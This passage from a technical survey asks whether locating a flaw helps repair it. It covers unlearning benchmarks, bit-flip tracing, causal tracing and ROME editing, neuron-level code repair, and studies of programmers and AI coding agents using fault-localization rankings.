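Localization precision measures whether a method changed the right weights. Each weight gets a score, such as how much it changed during unlearning, and the precision is the chance that a randomly chosen weight from the planted set has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. It is 1 when every planted weight scores higher than every other weight, and it averages 0.5 when the scores are random. Suppose two planted weights changed by 0.9 and 0.3, and three others changed by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each planted weight with each of the others gives six pairs. The planted weight changed more in five of them, so the precision is 5/6, or about 0.83.

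Besides the size of each weight's change, Boglioni and colleagues scored whether unlearning had reversed the change made by planting, and how the weight's change compared with the change the same method made in a model without planted weights. They also combined these scores, and for each method reported whichever score or combination gave the highest precision.

The table shows the range over four kinds of data (email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's license numbers). The last two columns give the percentage of tokens in the smaller model's answers that still matched the planted data when it had to forget email addresses.

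| Method | Precision, 1 billion weights | Precision, 7 billion weights | Data to forget | Data to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63% | 59% |
| MemFlex | 0.500–0.501 | 0.500 | 37% | 98% |
| SimNPO | 0.515–0.516 | 0.512–0.516 | 18% | 100% |
| OracleGrad (knows the planted weights) | 0.913–0.915 | 0.910–0.911 | 2% | 100% |

None of the three ordinary methods concentrated its changes on the planted weights to any useful degree. Most strikingly, SimNPO made the model forget most of the email addresses while changing the weights that held them barely more than the others. A model's answers are therefore poor evidence that an unlearning method has found where the information is stored.

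### Whether scattered weights are a fair target

AlphaEdit and MemFlex were almost certain to score close to 0.5. Both begin by choosing whole parts of the network, such as layers. But the experimenters scattered the planted weights at random, so every large part contains about the same share of them, roughly 15% for the three groups to be forgotten. No choice of layers could therefore beat chance. Boglioni and colleagues also checked precision within the chosen parts and found it no better, so the methods did not target the right weights there either. However, neither method was meant to pick out single weights in no particular pattern.

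Masks made up of complete neurons and attention heads would have tested the three methods more fairly. Boglioni and colleagues also used such masks in early trials, and the models memorized the data about as well as with scattered weights. The team chose scattered weights because they work for any network design. It would be interesting to see how the three methods do with masks of complete neurons and heads, and how slimming and hard concrete do on LACUNA. Those two were the best at finding planted sentences, but nobody has reported trying them on LACUNA.

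A flaw from ordinary training could be easier to find than these scattered weights if it follows the network's structure, for instance by lying mostly in one layer or along one direction. It could also be harder to find, because nothing would confine it to a small share of the weights. Boglioni and colleagues concede that memories in dense models may not be very localized. LACUNA is good evidence that a network can keep information in a definite set of weights when someone puts it there, and that popular unlearning methods miss that set. It doesn't settle how well those methods would work on a flaw that arose in ordinary training.

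### What happened with the right weights

OracleGrad, the last method in the table, receives the list of planted weights and can change only those, so its precision is high by design. The score presumably falls short of 1 because the method left some of the permitted weights almost unchanged. Its training simply makes the model worse at recalling the data to forget and better at recalling the data to keep. It removed nearly all the email addresses and did little damage elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the larger model's score moved by between −1.5 and +0.7 points, while SimNPO lowered it by 25 to 31 points.

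Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten data, and found that missing the planted weights did not always make the forgetting easier to undo. They trained each model briefly to answer questions about a separate set of people, then prompted it 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's details it revealed at least once. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, SimNPO leaked somewhat more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large portion of them. But SimNPO protected phone and license numbers as well as OracleGrad did, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model.

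The comparison also can't separate the effect of which weights are changed from the effect of the training goal, because OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in both. Running OracleGrad's training on the same number of randomly chosen wrong weights would separate the effect of knowing the flaw's location from the effect of changing few weights.

### A single flipped bit

Some damage to a network has a definite location without being trained in. A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and a hardware fault, cosmic radiation or a deliberate attack can flip a bit. In a common 8-bit format, 00000101 stands for 5, and flipping its first bit gives 10000101, which stands for −123.

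In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) flipped single bits in two Llama models, one with 3 billion weights and the other with 8 billion. A single flip could cut the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU from 61% to 3.2%, and the larger model's from 69% to 3.9%. Guessing would get about 25%, so the damaged models mostly failed to give a usable answer.

If a clean copy of the model is available, BitFlipScope runs the clean and damaged copies on the same inputs and looks for the first block (an attention layer plus a feed-forward layer) after which their internal vectors diverge. It narrows the search to one of the block's two layers, then to a table of weights, and finally to the flipped bit. It found the damage at every site Karamat and colleagues tested, in four blocks of each model. Copying the clean weights back restored the original accuracy every time.

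When no clean copy is available, the tool turns each block's contribution to the residual stream up and down a little and records how the model's loss changes. Turning up an undamaged block makes little difference, but turning up a corrupted one makes the loss rise sharply, and turning it down makes the loss fall. This identified the right block among about 30 in each model in all eight cases, and raised no false alarm on an undamaged copy of the smaller model. It can't identify the corrupted weight or what its value should be. The best available repair was to switch off the whole block, which brought accuracy back up to 51% in the smaller model and 56% in the larger one.

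Karamat and colleagues' result of eight out of eight is impressive, but they chose bits whose corruption would do as much harm as possible. Damage that ruins nearly every answer is much easier to trace than a flaw like the camel network's, which affects only one kind of photo.

### Damage that suits the repair tool

Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, planted subtler damage in five small models and let another language model try to repair it. The small models had to complete sentences with adjectives such as "hot" or "cold". The researchers altered the outgoing weights of 64 neurons in each of two layers, pushing the output toward words of hesitation and away from the right answers.

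The repairing model had access to summaries of the damaged model's outputs, activations and weights. It then selected layers, neurons and a direction, and a program removed everything along that direction from the selected weights. Removing the damage this way can also remove part of the original weights. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights were (1, 2) and the damage added (3, 0), they became (4, 2). Removing everything along the first axis gives (0, 2), which loses the original 1 as well as the added 3.

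The table compares the repairing model with two simpler ways of choosing what to remove, a fixed rule and a general-purpose search that could test five candidates. The figures are percentages of correct completions. The table omits the two BERT models because the damage barely lowered their scores on this test.

| Damaged model | Before damage | After damage | Fixed rule | General-purpose search | Language model |
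|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 75.0 | 2.1 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| Pythia | 70.3 | 0 | 66.1 | 0 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 76.6 | 0 | 54.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 |

Subtracting the exact damage restored the original scores, as expected. The language model came close to those scores on all three, but so did at least one simpler method in each case. Another automatic method chose the right two layers of Pythia but still left its score at zero, presumably because it picked the wrong neurons or direction within those layers.

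In a harder version, Bolla and colleagues damaged an attention head, the overall scale of two feed-forward layers and a set of feed-forward neurons at once. The language model making the repairs identified the damaged places in all 15 cases, and average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 71.3%, compared with 71.9% before the damage. A fixed script with the same three candidate repairs did equally well. Bolla and colleagues admit that the language model may have had a hint, because the software revealed the name of the fault type at the start, which could give away some details of the damage.

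The last experiment is the most informative about flaws that arise in training. Bolla and colleagues trained four of the models badly instead of altering their weights directly, then applied a scripted search with similar repair tools. They compared this with brief further training on correct examples of the task. The table gives average accuracy, which was 71.9% before the bad training.

| Bad training | Before repair | After scripted repair | After further training instead |
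|---|---|---|---|
| On unrelated text | 34.9% | 35.5% | 74.6% |
| With too high a learning rate | 60.2% | 60.8% | 76.8% |
| With wrong labels | 50.8% | 50.8% | 71.9% |

The scripted repairs achieved almost nothing. The tools had worked on planted damage because both the damage and the repair were a few simple changes in a few places. MUSE did badly on real program faults for much the same reason. The further training doesn't show where the flaws were either, since it may have taught the models the task from scratch instead of undoing what had gone wrong.

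### Giving knowledge a place from the start

If ordinary training leaves no clear location, developers could build models that have one. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each feed-forward layer, 500 neurons are active for every article. Each article also uses its own random set of 100 neurons from a separate pool of 8,000. A fact that appears in only one article tends to end up in that article's set, because training on the other articles keeps changing the shared neurons. The shared neurons store facts that many articles repeat.

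To make the model forget an article, Ghosal and colleagues switched off its set of neurons and used the set belonging to the most similar article. The model lost most of the facts found only in the first article and kept those that other articles shared, much like a model they had retrained without the article. Even here, only the combination of neurons is specific to an article. Each of the 6 million articles uses 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, so each neuron serves about 75,000 articles.

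## Does knowing the place help to repair the flaw?

People usually look for a flaw to fix it, and it seems obvious that knowing where it is would help. Researchers can test this most easily in ordinary software, where they know the locations of many faults and can tell someone where to look.

### Programmers with a ranked list

Jones and Harrold assumed that programmers recognize a fault when they reach it. Parnin and Orso tested this in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011) by giving people Tarantula's ranking and recording how they used it. The participants were graduate students at Georgia Tech, some with industry experience, and they had 30 minutes to fix each of two bugs. One bug, in a Tetris game of about 2,400 lines, made square blocks rise when the player rotated them. The other, in NanoXML, a library of about 4,400 lines that reads XML files, made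 the program report that two matching tags did not match.

The tool listed the program's statements in order of suspiciousness, and clicking on one opened the code there. The main experiment had 24 participants in two groups. One group had the tool for the Tetris bug, and the other had it for the NanoXML bug. Each group had only ordinary debugging tools for its other bug. The table gives average times in minutes and seconds.

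| Bug | With the ranking | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 12:42 | 14:14 |
| NanoXML | 20:16 | 22:30 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Among the ten participants who fixed both bugs, those with the ranking took 8:51 for Tetris and those without it took 14:28, a significant difference. But Parnin and Orso chose these ten after looking at the results, so this is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

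In a follow-up with ten more people, the researchers gave one group the original ranked lists and the other group lists in which they had moved the faulty statement. They lowered the Tetris fault from 7th place to 35th and raised the NanoXML fault from 83rd to 16th. The group with the changed lists was slower on both bugs, including the one whose fault now ranked higher, but neither difference was significant. With so few people, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

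What participants did is more informative than how long they took. Ten participants in the main experiment clicked on the faulty statement in the list, but only one then stopped using the tool. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Participants also skipped around the list instead of reading it from the top, and many said its main benefit was pointing them in the right direction. Four of the people whose Tetris fault had dropped to 35th place reached it through the third-ranked statement, which was in the same function.

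The ranking may have improved the quality of the repairs, which the times don't measure. The Tetris fault was a wrong setting for the number of ways a square can be turned. Several participants without the tool left that setting alone and changed the rotation code so that the block stopped rising. Nobody who used the ranking to fix the bug did this. Parnin and Orso suggest that a localization tool may help programmers to correct the fault instead of just stopping the failure, though they call the observation preliminary.

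### AI agents that can search for themselves

AI agents now do much of this work, and they can search a program without a ranked list. Shi and colleagues tested whether a list still helps them. They used three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and six recent localization methods, three for each of two bug collections. Each model tried to repair every bug without guidance, then again with each method's output added to its instructions. In total, there were 16,248 attempts and 18 comparisons.

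The share of bugs repaired fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons, with changes ranging from −4.45 to +0.40 percentage points. None of the changes was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The 17 decreases are also weaker evidence of harm than 17 independent results would be, because each attempt without guidance served as the baseline for three methods. A baseline that did well by chance would make all three look worse.

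More accurate lists did not help much either. When a method's first suggestion was correct, the change in repair success ranged from −2.6 to +1.7 points. Missing the fault completely had a larger effect, lowering repair success by up to 12.3 points.

The likely reason is that the agents could find the code on their own. Without guidance, they opened a file changed by the reference patch in 88.6% to 99.4% of cases. With the lists, they reached such a file up to two steps sooner, but hardly more often. Bugs that are easy to locate also tend to be easy to fix. Without guidance, GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 79.2% of the Defects4J bugs that one method located with its first guess, compared with 63.0% of those that the method missed.

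Even a perfect list would have limited value. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct locations, taken from the reference patches, and descriptions of each bug's cause. They tested this on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the same tasks with location clues removed from the bug reports, 480 tasks whose reports include images, and 221 tasks that need larger repairs. The table gives the percentage of tasks repaired.

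| Guidance | Python tasks | Location clues removed | Reports with images | Larger repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 68.4 | 33.3 | 50.2 |
| Correct files | 74.2 | 72.4 | 34.6 | 52.0 |
| Correct functions or classes | 76.2 | 73.0 | 35.2 | 53.8 |
| Cause of the bug | 77.8 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 52.9 |
| Correct functions or classes, and cause | 80.0 | 81.4 | 42.1 | 52.9 |

Correct locations alone raised success by 0.8 to 4.6 points. They helped more when the bug report gave fewer clues, as expected if the agent otherwise works out the location from the report. A description of the cause helped more than the location in three of the four columns. This comparison needs some caution because an AI agent that could see the reference patch wrote the descriptions. Its instructions were to leave out the location and the fix, but a good description of a cause can still suggest the fix.

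Accurate locations reduced the agent's effort more than they improved its success at repair. They cut the number of tokens the agent read and wrote during repair by 11.3% to 39.2%. The six real methods also usually saved tokens during repair, but producing their lists used so many that the total rose in 13 of the 18 comparisons and more than doubled in two.

Some repairs succeeded in places that the benchmark counts as wrong. Shi and colleagues read 40 attempts in which every suggested location was incorrect. In 23, the agent made its main change in the suggested code anyway, and nine of those patches passed all the tests. Agents that moved elsewhere did better, succeeding in 13 of 17 attempts, so the reference location still mattered somewhat.

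### How causal tracing finds a fact

Many methods for repairing language models also find where to edit before making the change. The best-known example is in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The paper covers facts rather than flaws, but changing a wrong fact is a simple kind of repair.

Their localization method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the researchers record all the model's internal vectors as it answers normally. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which obscures the prompt's subject. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model finish. If the right answer returns, that vector carried information needed for it.

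tracing effect = probability of the right answer when restored − its probability when corrupted

In an example from Hase and Bansal, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.462, it would recover half of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating this for every token and layer produces a map of where the information is during the run.

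Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the output of the feed-forward layers mattered much more than that of the attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

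### How ROME rewrites it

To test this idea, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats W, the second weight table of a feed-forward layer, as a lookup table. The activations of the layer's neurons are the key k, and the layer's output, Wk, is the value stored under that key.

Suppose someone wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first finds the key by running the model on several texts that end in "The Space Needle" and averaging the activations at the last token. It then searches for a value that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it, while leaving the model's general description of the Space Needle mostly unchanged. Finally, it changes the table so that the key retrieves the new value.

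new W = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (u · k)

Here u is k adjusted so that the edit interferes as little as possible with other keys, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text. If all directions are equally common among the other keys, u can be k itself.

For example, a layer with two neurons might pass their activations on unchanged. If the key is (1, 1), the layer's output is also (1, 1). To reach the new value, (3, 1), the output has to change by (2, 0). ROME changes the table as follows.

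| | Old table | New table |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1 × first neuron + 0 × second neuron | 2 × first neuron + 1 × second neuron |
| Second output | 0 × first neuron + 1 × second neuron | 0 × first neuron + 1 × second neuron |

The key (1, 1) now gives (3, 1). The key (1, −1), which is at right angles to it, still gives (1, −1), so the edit does not change a fact stored there. The key (1, 0) partly overlaps with the edited key, and its output changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0).

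The formula replaces the layer's current output with v. It works the same way whether or not that layer was involved in the original fact, so a successful edit doesn't confirm where the fact was stored. On a test with 10,000 records, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time, but ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did so 99.6% of the time. ROME's main claimed advantage was that its edits carried over to new wordings without spreading to unrelated subjects.

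### Tracing does not predict the best layer to edit

Hase and Bansal tested the connection directly in 2023. They used 652 facts for which GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already gave the correct answer. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at different layers and then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked better in layers with larger tracing effects.

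They measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor could explain. A factor that predicted success perfectly would explain 100%.

| Factor | Variance in editing success explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect in that layer | 1.6% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

When the layer was already known, the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change.

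These figures are a little less dramatic than they look, because ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement, on average, at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and Bansal also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident in it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points.

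Tracing added only about 3 points even in their best result, which came from a task they designed to resemble causal tracing. In that task, the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. They also checked whether tracing predicted how well an edit carried over to paraphrases or how little it disturbed facts about similar subjects, and reached the same conclusion.

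Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had themselves guessed that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, tracing might correctly locate where the model stores a fact without helping to choose which layer to edit.

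These experiments used GPT-J, a model from 2021, and concern short factual statements, so they can't settle the question for other flaws. Lee and colleagues asked a similar question about forgetting in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025). Boglioni and colleagues, summarizing this line of work, say that when editing or unlearning succeeds, it isn't because the method targets the weights that localization selects.

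### A case where the traced layers did better

In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) report a different result for models that answer questions about images. They wanted a model to forget personal facts about certain people, such as where someone lives, when shown that person's face. They used causal tracing to rank the feed-forward layers of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL and trained only the top seven. They then repeated the training on other sets of layers.

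The table gives the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly. Ideally, the first number would be low and the second high.

| Layers trained | People to forget | People to keep |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| All layers | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| Top-ranked feed-forward layers | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| Middle-ranked feed-forward layers | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| Lowest-ranked feed-forward layers | 16.0 | 17.2 |
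| Random feed-forward layers | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention layers with the largest tracing effects | 74.0 | 76.5 |

Training the top-ranked layers gave the best balance, while training the lowest-ranked or random ones destroyed the model's ability to answer questions about anyone. That collapse is oddly large, given that training all the layers at once did much less damage, so the result may support localization less strongly than it appears to. The rule for picking top-ranked layers also excluded the model's first two layers. If those layers are fragile and the other sets included them, part of the difference could come from that rule instead of the tracing. Ko and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

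Tracing alone can be misleading. It also showed a clear peak in the attention layers, but training those layers caused little forgetting. Ko and colleagues therefore used two further tests. They copied weights from a model that could recognize the people into one that couldn't, to see which weights transferred that ability, and they checked which parts of the model shared the fewest important weights with ordinary vision. The results of all three tests favored feed-forward layers in the early and middle part of the model.

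This doesn't directly contradict Hase and Bansal, who asked whether a single fact's trace predicts the best layer for editing it. Ko and colleagues averaged traces over many people and used the result to choose a general region. Averages may be good enough to rule out bad regions even if individual traces provide little information.

### The neurons to blame and the neurons to patch

The newest evidence concerns individual neurons. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, studied language models that write outdated code. For example, a new version of a library removed an option called `loop` from one of its functions, but a model trained earlier kept including it. Where the correct code has a closing parenthesis, the model predicted a comma instead, followed by the old option.

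The repair method ASTRA starts with a reference solution and finds every token at which the model fails or only narrowly succeeds. It measures the correct token's lead, which is its logit minus that of its strongest competitor, and aims for a lead of at least five. A feed-forward neuron affects the lead by adding a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. ASTRA scores each neuron by the size of this effect.

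score = |activation × effect of the neuron's vector on the lead|

The repair method selects high-scoring neurons and calculates the smallest change to their vectors that would give every failing token the lead it needs. It must calculate this for all the tokens together because correcting one can disrupt another that uses the same neurons. Because the change also affects later layers, the method runs the model again and corrects any tokens that still fail, for up to ten rounds.

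A neuron that contributes heavily to the failure is not necessarily the best one to change. Suppose two neurons push the model toward the comma, and the right token's lead has to rise by 6.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 |
| Effect of its vector on the lead | −4 | −0.5 |
| Score | 4 | 1.5 |
| Change in the smallest patch | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Resulting rise in the lead | 0.6 | 5.4 |

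Neuron 1 causes most of the error and gets the higher score. But neuron 2 is more active, so a change to its vector has three times the effect of an equal change to neuron 1's, and 90% of the smallest patch is applied to neuron 2.

To see how often this happens in real models, Gu and colleagues calculated the smallest patch when every neuron in the selected layers could change. They then compared the neurons that contributed most to this patch with those that scored highest for the failure. The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged between 0.37 and 0.53. The overlap between the top neurons (the number on both lists divided by the number on either) averaged between 0.15 and 0.20. Two lists of 100 neurons would therefore share 26 to 33. Unrelated lists would have an overlap of about 0.02, or four neurons.

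Blame is therefore a much better guide than chance, but most of the neurons it selects are not the best ones to patch. This follows partly from the definitions, because the blame score depends on what a neuron's vector does now, while the patch depends mainly on how active the neuron is. Gu and colleagues also point out that the best neurons to patch are not a true location of the flaw, since many other sets of neurons could support a working patch.

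### Does the choice of neurons change the repair?

Gu and colleagues therefore compared repairs as well as lists. They kept the method of calculating the patch and the number of neurons the same, but chose the neurons in three ways. Two used gradients, and the third used ASTRA's score, which measures a neuron's effect in the same terms as the patch. They tested three models on Python and Rust tasks, repairing the original model separately for each task. The repaired model then had to write working code without a reminder of the new interface. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, measured on a third of each collection.

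| Model and language | No repair | Activation × gradient | Gradient of the lead | ASTRA's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B, Python | 7.2 | 29.8 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| MiniCPM5-1B, Rust | 5.1 | 64.0 | 68.6 | 74.6 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Python | 13.5 | 25.0 | 27.9 | 61.1 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Rust | 34.7 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 89.0 |
| OxCoder-9B, Python | 15.4 | 40.4 | 42.3 | 46.2 |
| OxCoder-9B, Rust | 28.4 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 80.5 |

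ASTRA's score was significantly better than both alternatives in three of the six cases: both OpenCoder cases and the Rust tasks with MiniCPM5. On OxCoder's Rust tasks, both gradient scores did slightly better than ASTRA's. The neurons found with ASTRA's score also needed smaller changes in all six cases.

The choice of neurons can clearly matter, most of all for OpenCoder on Python. But choosing them by even the weakest of the three scores raised the average from 17% to 53%, about three-quarters of the improvement with ASTRA's score, which raised it to 65%. The comparison did not include randomly chosen neurons, so it is unknown how much of the improvement would remain with them.

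The method of calculating the patch mattered more. ASTRA's success rate fell by 34.2 percentage points when it corrected the failing tokens one at a time instead of together, and by 31.4 points when it aimed for a lead of one instead of five. In NeuRecover's tests on image classifiers, a better scoring rule for candidate repairs also seemed to help more than a better choice of weights.

On the full collections, Gu and colleagues compared ASTRA with three other methods. AlphaEdit, one of the methods that missed the planted personal data, always edits layers 4 to 8 in this comparison. STAR chooses layers by switching off their feed-forward parts and then updates selected neurons. Low-rank adaptation trains a small set of added weights without trying to locate the failure. The table again shows the percentage of tasks solved.

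| Model and language | No repair | AlphaEdit | STAR | Low-rank adaptation | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B, Python | 7.4 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 7.7 | 40.2 |
| MiniCPM5-1B, Rust | 6.2 | 26.4 | 45.2 | 11.6 | 77.1 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Python | 17.4 | 31.2 | 39.7 | 23.5 | 61.9 |
| OpenCoder-8B, Rust | 37.1 | 57.8 | 64.0 | 52.4 | 90.8 |
| OxCoder-9B, Python | 20.3 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 45.2 | 47.3 |
| OxCoder-9B, Rust | 32.5 | 62.9 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 82.8 |
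| Average | 20.1 | 38.7 | 48.4 | 35.8 | 66.7 |

ASTRA did best in every row, though its lead over STAR and low-rank adaptation on OxCoder's Python tasks was not significant. It also stayed ahead on reworded test prompts. The comparison probably favors ASTRA somewhat, because Gu and colleagues chose its settings using part of the same collections and ran the other methods with default settings. Leaving out the tasks used to choose the settings barely changed the averages.

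Low-rank adaptation came second on OxCoder, although it doesn't look for the failure at all. ASTRA changed only layers after the first 58% of the model, while AlphaEdit changed only early layers and still nearly doubled the share of tasks solved. Changes in quite different places can evidently reduce the same outdated habit, although some places seem to work better than others.

### What a location may still be good for

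Hase and Bansal suggest that causal tracing shows where a model carries information during a run, while an editor needs to know where a change would have the desired effect. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. The difference fits the earlier distinction between five meanings of location. It also creates a problem for people who defend localization, because many researchers have relied on successful edits to confirm that they found the right place.

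The right place to edit may also depend on what the repair has to withstand. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the stage where a model looks up a fact from the later stage where it extracts the answer. If someone edits only the later stage, the fact may remain in the residual stream, where an attacker could find another way to extract it. The paper therefore proposes editing the lookup stage. A standard test that prompts the model for the fact in the usual way might not distinguish between the two repairs.

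Knowing the location might instead reduce the effort of repair. In software it did, as long as finding the location took no effort. For networks, *SIMU* (2025) describes the appeal of unlearning methods that first choose important parts of a model and then update only those, so they change far fewer weights. That doesn't guarantee a faster repair. ASTRA averaged 2.7 seconds per task, compared with 1.3 seconds for low-rank adaptation.

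A more important hope is that targeted repairs will do less damage elsewhere, but the evidence is mixed. Ko and colleagues found less damage when they targeted the traced layers, and Boglioni and colleagues' method that was given the locations of the planted weights removed the data while preserving the rest of the model. Gu and colleagues measured side effects by repairing one programming problem at a time and checking how closely the model's answers to 32 others still matched the reference solutions. ASTRA lowered the similarity score by 0.1% and 2.0% on the two larger models and by 4.1% on the small one. Low-rank adaptation raised the score by 0.1% on one of the larger models and lowered it by 2.4% on the other and by 0.2% on the small one. Choosing neurons carefully gave no clear advantage in this test.

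Location probably matters most when a repair has to be very small. A ROME edit changes a whole table of weights and can give almost any output for a chosen key, so its success in nearly every layer is not surprising. A repair limited to one weight has far fewer options, and in Arachne's tests a randomly chosen weight never worked. Hase and Bansal compared fine-tuning one layer with fine-tuning five adjacent layers, and tracing predicted success about equally poorly in both cases. But even one layer has far more weights than Arachne changed, so their comparison does not show whether location matters for repairs that small.

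### The same weak link for different reasons

Better localization has brought smaller gains than one might expect in both programs and networks. Giving an agent the correct location raised its success by a few points, and causal tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. In either case, a repair can also succeed somewhere other than the reference location.

But the reasons seem to differ. The location of a bug is often useful, but an agent repairing a program nearly always reaches the relevant file even without help. Being told the location adds little because the agent can work it out from the bug report, the tests and the code, though it helps more when the report has fewer clues. The place where a network stores a fact is hard to find, and a method that edits the network may never reach it, but changing the output often doesn't require finding it. ROME can override the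 stored answer from another layer, and low-rank adaptation can train the network to compensate for an outdated habit without locating it.

A wrong repair is also easier to recognize in a program than in a network. A reviewer can read a patch to the Tetris rotation code and see that it leaves the wrong setting in place. Nobody can read a changed table of weights this way, so researchers need further tests to tell whether an edit removed a false belief or only covered it up. For example, they can reword the question or try to recover the old answer.

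Software agents often benefited most from an explanation of the cause combined with the location. For a network, an explanation may not lead to a location in the weights. Someone who learns that the camel network relies on sand could look for the neurons that respond to sand, but could also just collect photographs of cows on beaches and retrain the network.
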